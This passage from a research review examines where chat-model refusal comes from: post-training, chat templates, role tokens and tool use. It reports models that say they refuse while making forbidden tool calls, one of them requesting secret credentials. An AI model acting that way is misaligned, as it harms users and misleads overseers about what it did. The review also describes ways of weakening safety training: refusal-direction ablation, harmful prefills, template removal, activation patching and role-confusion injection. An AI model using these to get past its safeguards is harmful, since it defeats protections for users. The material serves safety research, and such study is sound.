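Studies from 2025 and 2026 attribute more of the refusal to post-training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B with plain user and assistant labels. The base model refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, whereas Meta's chat version refused 98% of the harmful ones. The base model also refused less often than LLaMA 1, although the LLaMA 1 study used a different set of requests. One would expect the opposite if chatbot text were the main source of base-model refusals, because the newer model, from 2024, was probably trained on more of it.

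Du and colleagues then reversed the transfer, applying the base model's refusal direction to the chat model. They included the same Qwen and Gemma pairs as Kissane and colleagues.

| Chat model | Refuses harmful requests | After removing its own direction | After removing the base model's direction | Refuses harmless requests | After adding its own direction | After adding the base model's direction |
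|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer poorly from base to chat models. This is clearly right for Gemma and Llama, but less so for Qwen, where removing the base model's direction lowered refusals from 85% to 13%. Only Qwen's base model received the same template as its chat version, so some of the poor transfer in the other two may come from computing the base and chat directions under different prompts. For Llama, Du and colleagues also took the two directions from different token positions.

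Different prompts are unlikely to fully explain why the refusal direction transfers poorly from base to chat models. Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with a direction for truthfulness, which separates true statements from false ones, and it transferred with almost no loss. They also tested a second chat model, which Ai2 had fine-tuned from the same Llama base model on its own data. Adding that model's refusal direction to Meta's chat model made it refuse 98% of harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse 8%. The refusal directions of the two chat models, which different developers had post-trained, were therefore more similar in their effects to each other than to the base model's direction.

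Ai2 publishes intermediate versions of its models, so researchers can see roughly when the refusal direction appears. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) followed one of these models, OLMo 2 1B, from the base model through four stages of post-training. The base model refused little, and removing its candidate direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts, and its refusal direction already pointed almost the same way as in the final model. But removing the direction had a larger effect after the later stages.

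Labunets suggests that the refusal direction comes from the model learning how refusals begin. In the finished model, a training step towards the first word of a refusal moved the activations roughly along this direction, and a step towards random English words moved them the opposite way. This fits the format account, which emphasizes opening tokens, but it does not rule out the character account, because the first word of a refusal is also the reader's first sign that the speaker is careful.

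In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that in the larger and newer OLMo 3 7B, the base model's direction separating harmful from harmless requests had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. That is above chance, since 95% of comparable random directions scored below 0.070, but the two directions are still very different. Across thirteen checkpoints late in base training, the base model's direction settled into its final form without getting closer to the chat model's. By contrast, a simple probe could distinguish moral from neutral text at every checkpoint, and the directions for moral content were nearly complete before post-training began. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model's understanding of morality comes from base training, but that it learns to refuse mainly in post-training.

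Despite the apparent contradiction, this result can be compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that the chat model's refusal direction is already active in base models, because the two results measure different things. Suppose the chat model's refusal direction is (1, 0), and that in the base model harmful requests differ from harmless ones by (1, 6). The cosine similarity is 1/√37, or about 0.16, close to the value for OLMo 3, but harmful requests still score one unit higher along the chat model's direction. A base model can therefore separate the two kinds of request along that direction even if most of the difference between them lies in other directions. Post-training may have connected this small component to refusal.

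### Why the origin does not settle the dependence

Base models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and some refuse the harmful ones when a prompt makes them write as an assistant. Post-training makes refusal reliable, and in several pairs of base and chat models it changes the internal direction that controls refusal. Comparing the two kinds of model can't establish much more, because post-training changes the likely speaker, that speaker's character and the response to the chat template at the same time.

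The Llama model's refusal rates alone, 21% before post-training and 98% after, do not show how post-training increased refusals. If only the assistant character refuses, the base model's 21% is the probability that it writes as an assistant multiplied by how often that assistant refuses. The base model might write as an assistant 30% of the time and refuse 70% of harmful requests when it does. Post-training could then raise refusals to 70% just by making the assistant the only speaker. But if the base model writes as an assistant 70% of the time and refuses 30% of harmful requests when it does, the same change would raise refusals only to 30%, and most of the increase to 98% would have to come from making the assistant more careful. Post-training could also teach the model to refuse whenever a harmful request comes before the assistant header, without relying on the assistant character.

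A mechanism also need not keep the role it had in the base model. Adding the Llama base model's own direction raised that model's refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, but adding the same direction to the chat model had almost no effect. Even where the direction stays the same, as it largely seems to in Qwen, its trigger may have changed. The base model might activate it because a careful assistant is speaking, and the chat model because it has reached the header. To find out which trigger the chat model uses, researchers have to experiment on that model, for instance by removing the header while keeping it obvious that the Assistant is speaking.

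## Safety when the chat format is missing, altered or replaced by tool calls

Leaving out the chat template is the most direct way to test whether a chat model's refusals depend on it, because this changes only the layout, not the weights or the request. If the format account is right, most refusals should disappear. Under the other two accounts, much of the model's safety could remain.

### The same requests without the template

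*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2-Chat 7B was safer with its chat tokens but kept most of its safety without them. The researchers gave the model each request under labels for an instruction and a response, once as plain text and once inside the tokens that normally enclose a user's message. GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a failure. On 400 requests from categories in which models often fail, the failure rate was 4.75% with the tokens and 16.25% without them. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, the rate was below 0.2% in both formats.

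Two studies ran similar tests on newer models. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested three small chat models with the same kind of labeled plain text. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) compared two models with and without their templates on 210 harmful questions.

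| Chat model | Study | Harmful answers with the template | Harmful answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Lyu and colleagues | 5% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Budathoki and colleagues | 12% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Budathoki and colleagues | 12% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Budathoki and colleagues | 18% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Kim and colleagues | 17% | 33% |
| Qwen3 4B | Kim and colleagues | 42% | 24% |

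The three studies used different requests and standards of harm, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. Five of the six models gave harmful answers more often without the template, but still to only about a third of the requests or fewer. The sixth, Qwen3 4B, gave them less often without it.

The role markers explain only part of the difference. When Budathoki and colleagues removed only those markers, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 12% to 22%, compared with 36% when they sent the bare request. Qwen 2.5 gave harmful answers more often with the markers missing (49%) than with no template at all (32%). A partly missing template may confuse a model more than plain text does. No single component explained the results across all three models.

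In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that many chat models refused harmful requests less often when the input departed from the chat template, with Llama 2 the most resistant. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that even very small changes to the template could have this effect, although Llama 2 and Llama 3 were almost unaffected.

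Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with public weights. Jiang and colleagues could not change the template for Claude or Gemini because the developers' interfaces did not allow it. The only such evidence for Claude is the plain-text completions that Marks and colleagues describe.

### Whether the model still recognizes a request

A model that receives plain text may not treat it as a request. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) gives examples from base models. One prompt asked for a creative solution for Clara, an overworked pre-med student. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B replied only with another question, about how Clara should decide what to do. The base version of Gemma 3 12B wrote that good ideas would earn partial credit, as if it were continuing an exam paper.

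When Jiang and colleagues departed from the chat model Vicuna's template, 91% of its replies contained no refusal phrase, but a moderation model classified only 40% of the replies as harmful. About half were therefore neither refusals nor harmful answers, so counting only refusals would have greatly overstated the danger.

Counting harmful answers can make a model look safer than it is. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B stopped generating text almost immediately when Kim and colleagues asked it a complete question, so it scored 0% for harmful answers without refusing anything. Qwen3 4B might have scored better without its template for a similar reason. A test on harmless questions in the same format would show whether the model was still answering.

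Suppose that a model recognizes a harmful request as a request with probability r, and refuses with probability s when it does. If it otherwise gives a harmful answer, then

refusals = r · s  
harmful answers = r · (1 − s)

With the template, a model might recognize every harmful request as a request (r = 1) and refuse 90% of those it recognizes (s = 0.9), giving harmful answers to the other 10%. If removing the template halves r and leaves s unchanged, refusals fall to 45% and harmful answers fall to 5%, because the model neither refuses nor answers the requests it doesn't recognize.

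Lyu and colleagues also gave Llama 2-Chat grade-school math problems in the same formats, which allows a rough check. Its accuracy was 20.6% with the chat tokens and 9.1% without them. If the whole drop came from failing to recognize requests, the model recognized about 44% as many without the tokens, and harmful answers should have fallen from 4.75% to about 2%. They rose to 16.25%, so the model must also have become more willing to give such answers. This does not show that its safety depended on speaking as the Assistant, because a format that makes a model worse at math could also make it worse at noticing harm.

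Researchers could separate these explanations by sending harmful and harmless requests in two versions of the plain-text prompt, both without role tokens. Both would label the request clearly, but one would name the Assistant as the speaker answering, and the other would name someone else. If the model answers harmless requests equally well in both but refuses harmful ones mainly when the Assistant is named, safety depends on the character. If refusals of harmful requests are equally rare in both, and harmless answers are as good as with the template, the missing tokens are the more likely cause. If those refusals stay common in both, safety extends beyond the Assistant and its format. Lyu and Budathoki's labeled format comes close to this test, but it names no speaker.

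The harmless requests should also match the harmful ones in grammar. *Mood Matters* (2026) found that refusal depends partly on whether a request has a familiar form, such as a command, and that more varied safety training greatly reduced this dependence. Comparing harmful commands with harmless questions would therefore mix up the effect of harmfulness with the effect of grammar.

### How harmless fine-tuning interacts with the template

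Developers often fine-tune a chat model for a particular job, and even harmless training data can weaken its refusals. Lyu and colleagues tested whether the template used in this training affects how much the refusals weaken. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on grade-school math problems, using several templates, and tested each fine-tuned model with all of them. One template added Meta's safety prompt, a system message that tells the model it is a helpful, respectful and honest assistant and should be safe. The table gives averages over three training runs, with harmful answers measured on the 400 difficult requests.

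| Format in fine-tuning | Format in use | Math accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Chat | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| No fine-tuning | Chat with safety prompt | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| Chat | Chat | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Chat with safety prompt | Chat with safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Chat with safety prompt | Chat | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| Chat | Chat with safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |
| Plain text | Plain text | 33.0% | 40.1% |
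| Plain text | Chat with safety prompt | 23.8% | 0.4% |

Developers usually keep the same template for training and use, since a mismatch could hurt performance. In these tests, this practice reduced safety with every template. Lyu and colleagues recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and deploying with one, which they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing". This kept harmful answers to 1.1% and preserved most of the improvement in math. Stopping training early was less effective, because safety and math skill changed together. Training with one safety prompt and deploying with another did not solve the problem either.

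The recommendation also worked for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After fine-tuning on the same problems, the model gave harmful answers to 27% of the requests when the safety prompt was used in both training and use, but to 4.5% when it was added only for use. Llama 2-Chat, fine-tuned on a broader set of instructions, gave harmful answers to 36% of requests when both stages used the plain chat template, and to 2.5% when the safety prompt was added for use.

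Adding refusals to the training data helped more narrowly. Lyu and colleagues mixed in 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies, which nearly eliminated harmful answers to similar requests. They also wrote 100 prompts that began like math problems and ended with a harmful request. Even with the extra safety data, the model failed on 12% of these when it had the safety prompt during both training and use, and on 4% when it had the prompt only during use.

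The character account does not easily explain why the model trained with the safety prompt gave more harmful answers with the prompt (18.1%) than without it (6.8%). The prompt describes a careful assistant, and correct answers to math problems are no evidence that the assistant has become careless. Lyu and colleagues tentatively suggest that fine-tuning "overloads" the model's behavior under the training template, while under another template the model can still use the new skill and pay attention to any safety instructions. This explanation is close to the format account, because the safety prompt itself would become a cue to simply answer.

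But fine-tuning in the ordinary chat format also raised the share of plain-text requests that got harmful answers, from 11.75% to 34%. This suggests that safety is more than a set of responses to the chat format's tokens, since training with those tokens weakened it on requests without them.

Budathoki and colleagues studied safety in knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to match a larger model's predicted probabilities. They trained models on harmless instructions, in either the chat template or plain text, and then tested them in the chat template. On one set of harmful requests, Gemma's rate of harmful answers rose from 16% to 51% after training in the chat template, but only to 19% after training in plain text. They suggest that training on many harmless replies after the role markers weakens the association between those markers and refusal. But plain-text training also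 improved Gemma's ordinary answers much less, so it may have changed chat behavior less overall. The model trained in the chat template also became less safe in plain text, where its rate of harmful answers rose from 20% to 72%.

### When the model acts through tools

An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as email or a database. It writes a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its inputs, and software runs the function. The model still writes in the Assistant's turn, so the role marker and the character can stay the same while the form of the output changes. Tool use also reduces the problem of unrecognized requests, because an agent that completes a harmful task has understood what to do.

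*Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale, 2024) tested the ordinary version of the model on 28 harmful tasks, including bribery and theft of a password. In chat, the model refused to give advice on any of them. With tools, which included simulated email and a simulated cryptocurrency wallet, it completed 18 and refused 7. But the agent was told to carry out the tasks rather than asked for advice, and it also received long instructions on how to plan and use tools. Either difference could have affected its willingness.

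Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, matched the requests more closely. They wrote each harmful request in a chat version and in versions for use with tools, and used fixed rules to identify unsafe calls. Among requests that a model had refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe call under ordinary tool prompts was:

- 52% for Qwen3 14B
- 29% for Mistral 7B
- 23% for Llama 3.1 70B
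- 13% for Gemma 3 27B
- 10% for Command R 7B

Command R used tools for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used them for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so some of its apparent safety came from using tools less often in general rather than from good judgment. The tool versions of the requests named specific tools, which may have made the models more likely to call them.

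*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found similar problems in larger commercial models. The study gave six models, all current in February 2026, simulated tools for work in areas such as medicine, finance and law. Most of the harmful scenarios used known techniques for getting around refusals. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, avoided them in 21% to 33%. Naming the tools explicitly made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, so the wording of the requests cannot explain most of these failures.

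Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs, which accounts for much of its lead. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage came mainly from avoiding tools. That may be too harsh, because declining to act is often the right response to a harmful request, and looking only at runs with calls leaves out those cases.

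Unlike Gupta and colleagues, Cartagena and Teixeira compared words and actions within the same run. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times, and in 211 of those runs it also made a forbidden call. For Claude, 7% of verbal refusals came with such a call. Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound, because the scoring used the model's final message. A model could open a file, then identify it as confidential and refuse to share it. In most of the areas tested, opening the file was enough to count as a forbidden call.

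Other cases look more like separate habits for prose and for tool calls. GPT-5.2 sometimes masked personal details in its written reply but passed them unmasked to a tool. It is hard to see why a character who cared about privacy would do this, but the format account predicts it if training taught the model to protect such details only in prose.

One of Claude's failures fits the character account better. In its reasoning, Claude recognized an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to cooperate. It then requested four secret credentials anyway, on the grounds that the system's access controls would check whether the user had permission. The Assistant was still reasoning about safety, but it wrongly left the decision to those controls.

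Safety instructions also changed what the models did with tools. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a reminder to check that each action was authorized, the share of runs without forbidden calls rose from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. The tools and call format stayed the same, so the tool format alone did not prevent the models from acting more cautiously.

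## What role tokens carry inside the network

The chat template seems helpful for safety but not essential. Researchers have studied what it contributes by reading the activations on its tokens and changing them while the model was running.

### Why information collects before the reply

A language model moves information between tokens through components called attention heads. At each position, a head gives every token so far a weight and adds up what those tokens have stored:

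o_T = Σ_{i ≤ T} aᵢ vᵢ

Here o_T is the head's output at position T, vᵢ is the information that token i makes available (its value), and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. The sum excludes tokens after T, so the markers that open the user's turn can't carry information about the request that follows them. The tokens between the request and the reply come after the whole request, so they can carry information about it. The model chooses the first word of the reply at the last of these tokens, so any information that decides between "Sure" and "Sorry" has to reach that position.

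These tokens, essentially the assistant header, are also a convenient place for the model to summarize what came before. They are the same in every conversation, so the model can learn a fixed routine for gathering information there, and they have little meaning of their own to represent. Punctuation can apparently serve the same purpose. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a harmful and a harmless how-to question that both ended in a quotation mark. In Gemma 2 2B, the activations on the quotation mark influenced refusal much as those on the template tokens did.

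We should therefore expect the header to carry information about harm, as well as about the request's topic and language, so finding harm information there is not evidence for the format account. It is more useful to test whether the model depends on this summary when it could also read the request directly.

### Where the model reads the decision to refuse

Leong and colleagues studied six chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one with the same number of tokens.

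They first measured attention by adding up, for every head, the weight that the last template token gave to the request and to the template tokens after the request. They then compared these totals for harmful and harmless requests. On harmful requests, more heads shifted strongly towards the template tokens and away from the request. One head in Llama 3 8B focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request but on the role token "assistant" in a harmful one.

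The average shift in Llama 3 8B was small, with about 0.045 of the total weight moving to the template tokens. Llama 2 7B fits the pattern less well. Its heads moved 0.178 of their weight away from harmful requests, but only 0.025 went to the template tokens and nearly all the rest went to the first token of the input, which heads often attend to when they have nothing to add to the output. Jiang and colleagues also found Llama 2 the most resistant to changes in the template, so it may depend on the header less than the other models do.

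Attention weights show where a head reads, but not whether the reading affects the outcome. Leong and colleagues therefore used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. While a model processed a harmful request, they replaced the values that the last template token received from one region with values from the matching harmless request. A linear probe on the final layer measured how far the model leaned towards complying. They expressed the result as a share of the normal gap between the two kinds of request:

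effect = (patched score − harmful score) / (harmless score − harmful score)

If harmful requests score −6 and harmless ones score 4, a patch that raises a harmful request to 2 has an effect of 0.8.

Leong and colleagues found that replacing the values from the template tokens in a few important heads had a large effect, while replacing those from the request had little. In most of the models, the difference remained wide as they patched more heads. All the information about harm comes from the request, but the template tokens had already absorbed it before the patching, and the last token mostly used their summary rather than the request directly.

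Leong and colleagues then kept the replacement values in place while the models wrote whole replies. The models complied with many harmful requests whose text had not changed, at rates that matched or exceeded those of three established attacks. This held for two Llama 3 models that had resisted some of those attacks well. One reply to a harmful request opened with "A simple math problem!" before turning to what the user had asked. The opening apparently came from the harmless request that had supplied the values, and the rest from the real request. The summary at the header seems to govern mainly how a reply begins.

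In their last experiment, Leong and colleagues tried to detach safety from the template. They ran a harm probe, fitted at a template token, on the reply as the model wrote it. In Llama 3 8B, probes from the middle layers could also detect harmful text in the reply. Whenever the probe detected harm, they added the harm direction to the activations to trigger a refusal. On Gemma 2 9B, the success rates of the three attacks fell from 89%, 62% and 94% to 0%, 6% and 12%. On Llama 3 8B, one attack had never worked, and the other two fell from 30% and 57% to 3% and 16%. These figures cover only attacks, and a method that makes refusal easier to trigger also needs testing on harmless requests.

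This result matches the strongest form of the format account, because the representation of harm was available throughout the reply but the researchers had to link it to refusal themselves. They did not change the model's weights, so its learned dependence on the template remained. They don't claim that every safety-trained model has this dependence.

### Refusal after a harmful reply has begun

If the decision to refuse happens mostly at the header, refusal should be hard to recover once a harmful reply is under way. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment* with prefills taken from long harmful replies. On AdvBench requests, a 25-token prefill lowered the refusal rate of several models from about 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its rate fell below 25% with a 100-token prefill.

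At regular intervals during the reply, their defense copies the conversation, adds the assistant header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the defense stops the original reply. Otherwise it discards the copy and the reply continues. This restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even with prefills of 500 tokens. The model's weights were the same and the harmful text was still in its input, so the header's few familiar tokens accounted for the difference.

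The header made the models refuse selectively. With Gemma 2 9B, the defense raised refusals after a 500-token harmful prefill from about 1% or less to between 79% and 94%, depending on the set of requests. It interrupted at most 0.6% of answers in seven sets of ordinary questions, and 6.2% in a further set of harmless questions containing alarming words. The model was evidently using the content of the text before the header. The method worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1, because it depends on the model's existing tendency to refuse.

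Zhang and colleagues also fitted linear probes to tell harmful replies from harmless ones. They inserted the header every 25 tokens and read the activations on it. In every model family they tested, these probes were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out examples, consistently better than probes on the last token of the reply. The difference grew as the reply went on. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and harmless replies became easier to separate at the inserted header but harder to separate at the latest token of the reply.

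They then compared different inserted tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. The role token "assistant" often gave the best separation, sometimes better than the final token of the full header. Other header tokens and the word "assistant" alone also did much better than a line break.

A token that regularly comes just before a reply seems to be enough for the network to assess harm, even if the token isn't the Assistant's name. Several models in the study don't have that name in their headers. Gemma's role token is "model", and Llama 2 and Mistral have only a marker that closes the user's instruction, but probes on these tokens also worked.

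There are two reasons to be cautious about the accuracy figure. First, the harmful training examples and the harmful prefills in the main test all came from one GPT model that the researchers had made to comply, so the probe may have learned something about that model's writing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probes also caught harmful replies that the tested models had written themselves under attack. Second, a model can retain the information a probe detects without acting on it. After fine-tuning on harmful data, Gemma 2 9B continued most harmful prefills, but a probe on its header still flagged about 90% of them.

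Zhang and colleagues examined refusal more directly by following several internal features of Gemma 2 that are associated with refusing. The features were almost inactive during a harmful reply but strongly active on the re-inserted header, especially on the role token and the line break after it. This was a single example, and the tool that identified the features had been fitted to the base version of Gemma 2. Still, the result suggests that the header reactivates part of the refusal mechanism as well as making harm easier to detect.

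Zhang and colleagues attribute all this to the header's "repeated use in shallow-refusal training", in which refusals come at the very start of a reply.

### How the network represents who is speaking

If role tokens matter because they identify the speaker, changing them should change which speaker the network represents. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes to test this. Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for such a probe because text in the assistant's turn nearly always sounds like an assistant, so the probe could learn to rely on style instead of the role tokens.

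They avoided this by using the same text for every role. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text and placed each one in turn inside the system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool output tags, making 1,250 examples. They also used filler text to keep the passages at comparable positions. The probe received only the activations on the passage, not those on the tags. Since the words were identical, it could distinguish the roles only by how the tags changed the passage's activations.

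Then they applied the probes to a conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the assistant's text scored 96% on average for the assistant role. With all the tags removed, it still scored 92%. When the whole conversation was inside user tags, the assistant's text again scored 92% for the assistant role and only 1% for the user role.

The pattern held in 200 conversations with each of four models. Each model wrote its own assistant replies, so the text was in its normal voice. The replies scored between 93% and 100% for the assistant role with the correct tags, and still scored between 85% and 98% with everything inside tool tags.

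A probe trained only on tags also responds strongly to style, probably because tags and style almost always agree in post-training, so the network doesn't need to represent them separately. Both push the activations in the same direction, so a probe that finds this direction from the tags also detects style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the two feed into one representation of the role.

Tags can be detectable and still have less influence than style, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the probability that a passage belongs to the assistant is σ(t + s), where t is the tag's contribution, s is the style's, and σ is the squeezing function from the DPO formula. A correct tag contributes 2 and a wrong one −2. Neutral web text has s = 0, so the tag alone moves the probability from 12% to 88%, which is plenty for training a probe. If text in a typical assistant style has s = 5, the probability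 is 99.9% with the correct tag, 99.3% with no tag and 95% with the wrong tag.

Position can also signal a token's role. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input scored almost 100% for the system role, while a properly tagged system message placed 100 tokens later scored 5%. The network seems to have learned that system messages come first, and position outweighed the tag.

These representations partly predict behavior. Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b 160 prompts in which the system message and the user's message conflicted, and used the role scores to predict which instruction the model would follow. When they compared a case where the model followed the user with one where it followed the system message, the scores ranked the two correctly 74% of the time, compared with 59% for input length. The paper also describes an attack that exploits this confusion, and it succeeded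 more often when the model represented the inserted text more strongly as a trusted role.

The network can represent the assistant role without the header. This gives the character account some support, because a character could then keep its identity in plain text, and it may help explain why safety often survives without the chat template. But the probes measure whether a passage sounds like the assistant's output, not whether its author is careful. A harmful prefill written as a clear list of steps could score high for the assistant role. The network would then represent the assistant as speaking while the model continued to give dangerous instructions.

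### When a new label changes the response

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, June 2026) seems to contradict the idea that style matters more than tags. The researchers tested whether models would point out a mistake more readily when it appeared under a different role. They inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and selected tasks on which the model did not correct it unprompted. They then asked the model to check its work. In the comparison conditions, they first repeated the exact claim as a user message, as calculator output, or inside a system message labeled as memory.

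A response counted as a correction only if it identified the wrong claim and rejected it. The table shows results for some of the twelve combinations of model and task, each with 30 problems.

| Model and task | No copy | Copy as user message | Copy as tool output | Copy as system memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, math | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, math | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
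| Llama 3.3 70B, logic | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, math | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, math | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen3 30B, math | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20b, math | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

At least one new label produced a significant increase in ten of the twelve combinations, or nine after adjusting for the number of comparisons. The significant increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The two exceptions, one of which involved gpt-oss-20b, already had high correction rates without any copy.

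Repeating a claim could draw attention to it whatever its label, so Chen and colleagues also repeated it inside the model's own reasoning. For Qwen 2.5 72B on math problems, this raised the correction rate from 17% to only 23%, while the copy labeled as memory raised it to 70%. Setting the claim apart with brackets, a short prefix or a meaningless pair of markers gave rates of 33% to 40%. Separating the claim from the surrounding text therefore accounted for only part of the increase to 70%.

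The role token doesn't explain all of the remaining increase either. When the claim was in a system message with a nonsense word in place of "memory", the correction rate was 30%, no better than with a boundary alone, so much of the memory condition's advantage must have come from the word's meaning. The plain user message is better evidence that the role itself has an effect. It contained only the claim, and its correction rate was 43%, about 20 points above the rate for a copy in the model's own reasoning.

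Even without a relabeled copy, the models had usually noticed that something was wrong. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the correct final answer to 77% of the problems and Llama 3.3 70B to 70%, and none of the labels changed these rates significantly. Relabeling instead affected whether the model named the mistake. Chen and colleagues suggest that post-training gives models much more practice in responding to what others have written than in criticizing their own reasoning, so a model can more readily respond to a claim when it is relabeled as someone else's.

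In another test, Qwen 2.5 72B adopted a wrong claim in about 83% of cases when it appeared in the model's own reasoning, but in at most 3.3% when the same claim came from an external role. An instruction to trust the memory without checking raised the external-role rate to 70%, so the label alone did not determine how cautious the model was. The study covers errors in math and logic and does not test whether relabeling harmful text would change refusals.

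### How tags and style can both matter

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they used different kinds of text. Ye and colleagues tested whole replies with a strong assistant style, while Chen and colleagues relabeled short claims, such as an equation, that have no distinctive style. In the arithmetic above, s would be close to zero for such a claim, so the tag would determine who seems to be speaking. If this is right, relabeling should have less effect on a long passage in the model's usual reasoning style.

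The choice of models also matters. Both studies included gpt-oss-20b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Relabeling the claim as a user message or tool output made no significant difference in either model, and only the memory label significantly helped Qwen3. This is roughly what one would expect if tags had little influence on how these models represent the speaker, although gpt-oss-20b also had less room to improve. Relabeling had its largest effects in Llama 3.3 70B, which Ye and colleagues did not probe.

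The network may also hold information about roles in more than one place. Ye and colleagues read the activations only on the text between the tags. Later tokens can still attend to the tags directly, as the attention head in Llama 3 8B did when it shifted to "assistant". A passage's activations could therefore resemble those of assistant text while a nearby tag still affected how the model responded to the passage.

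Chen and colleagues found no internal sign of the relabeling effect. A probe on the final layer of Qwen 2.5 72B was 57% accurate at predicting which errors the model would correct, no better than always guessing the more common outcome. But they averaged the activations over all the tokens at the end of the prompt, which could easily hide a signal on one or two of them. The result leaves the cause of the behavioral effect open and is not strong evidence that the role label has no internal effect.

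### A summoned character or a practiced response

The header may affect refusal by bringing back the Assistant persona, which then declines to help, or simply because the model practiced refusing there. The restored refusals after a harmful prefill are the best evidence for deciding between these explanations.

On the character account, several hundred tokens of dangerous instructions should be strong evidence that the speaker is not a careful assistant, just as two compliant replies were in the earlier example. Putting the header back leaves all of that evidence in place, yet it restored the refusal rate to over 95% in Claude Sonnet 4. The practice reading explains this more easily, because the model learned to refuse after those header tokens. The character account can explain it only if the header is strong enough evidence to outweigh everything the speaker has just written.

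The header may produce part of the effect just by creating a break. A half-finished list of instructions leaves little room for a refusal, whoever is writing it, whereas a new turn allows a change of course. Chen and colleagues found that a boundary alone made models more willing to reject a claim, though for errors and not for harm. Zhang and colleagues found that header tokens make harm easier to detect than a line break does, but their comparison doesn't show which tokens bring refusals back.

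The practice reading also has a problem, because models without the template kept much of their safety. The model may gather its summary at whatever comes last before the reply, such as a line break, a label or the quotation mark in Gemma 2. The practice would then have taught it to refuse at the start of an answer, and the header would be only the clearest sign of where an answer starts. This weaker version of the format account is harder to distinguish from the character account, because plain text that signals the start of an answer often signals an assistant too.

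A better test would keep the turn break but change who speaks after it. After a harmful prefill, researchers could open a new turn under the usual role token, under a conscientious person's name, and under a ruthless person's name. If refusals returned almost as often for the conscientious person as for the Assistant, but not for the ruthless one, the character would matter more than the role tokens used in training. If refusals returned only under the usual role token, training on that token would be the better explanation. Role probes on the same text could show whether the model still represented the harmful prefill as the Assistant's words.

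## Whether the first-person wording of a refusal matters

When a chat model declines a request, the first word after the assistant header is usually "I". This pattern is so regular that researchers use it to measure refusal. The narrowest question about voice is whether a model's safety depends on saying "I can't" or whether it could be equally safe with impersonal wording.

### Measuring refusal by its first word

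Generating full replies to many prompts is slow, so Arditi and colleagues also estimated refusal from a model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. For each model family they chose a set R of tokens that usually open a refusal, and added up the probabilities of those tokens:

P_refusal = Σ_{t ∈ R} pₜ

They then converted the sum to log-odds, which spread out values close to 0 or 1:

refusal metric = log [ P_refusal / (1 − P_refusal) ]

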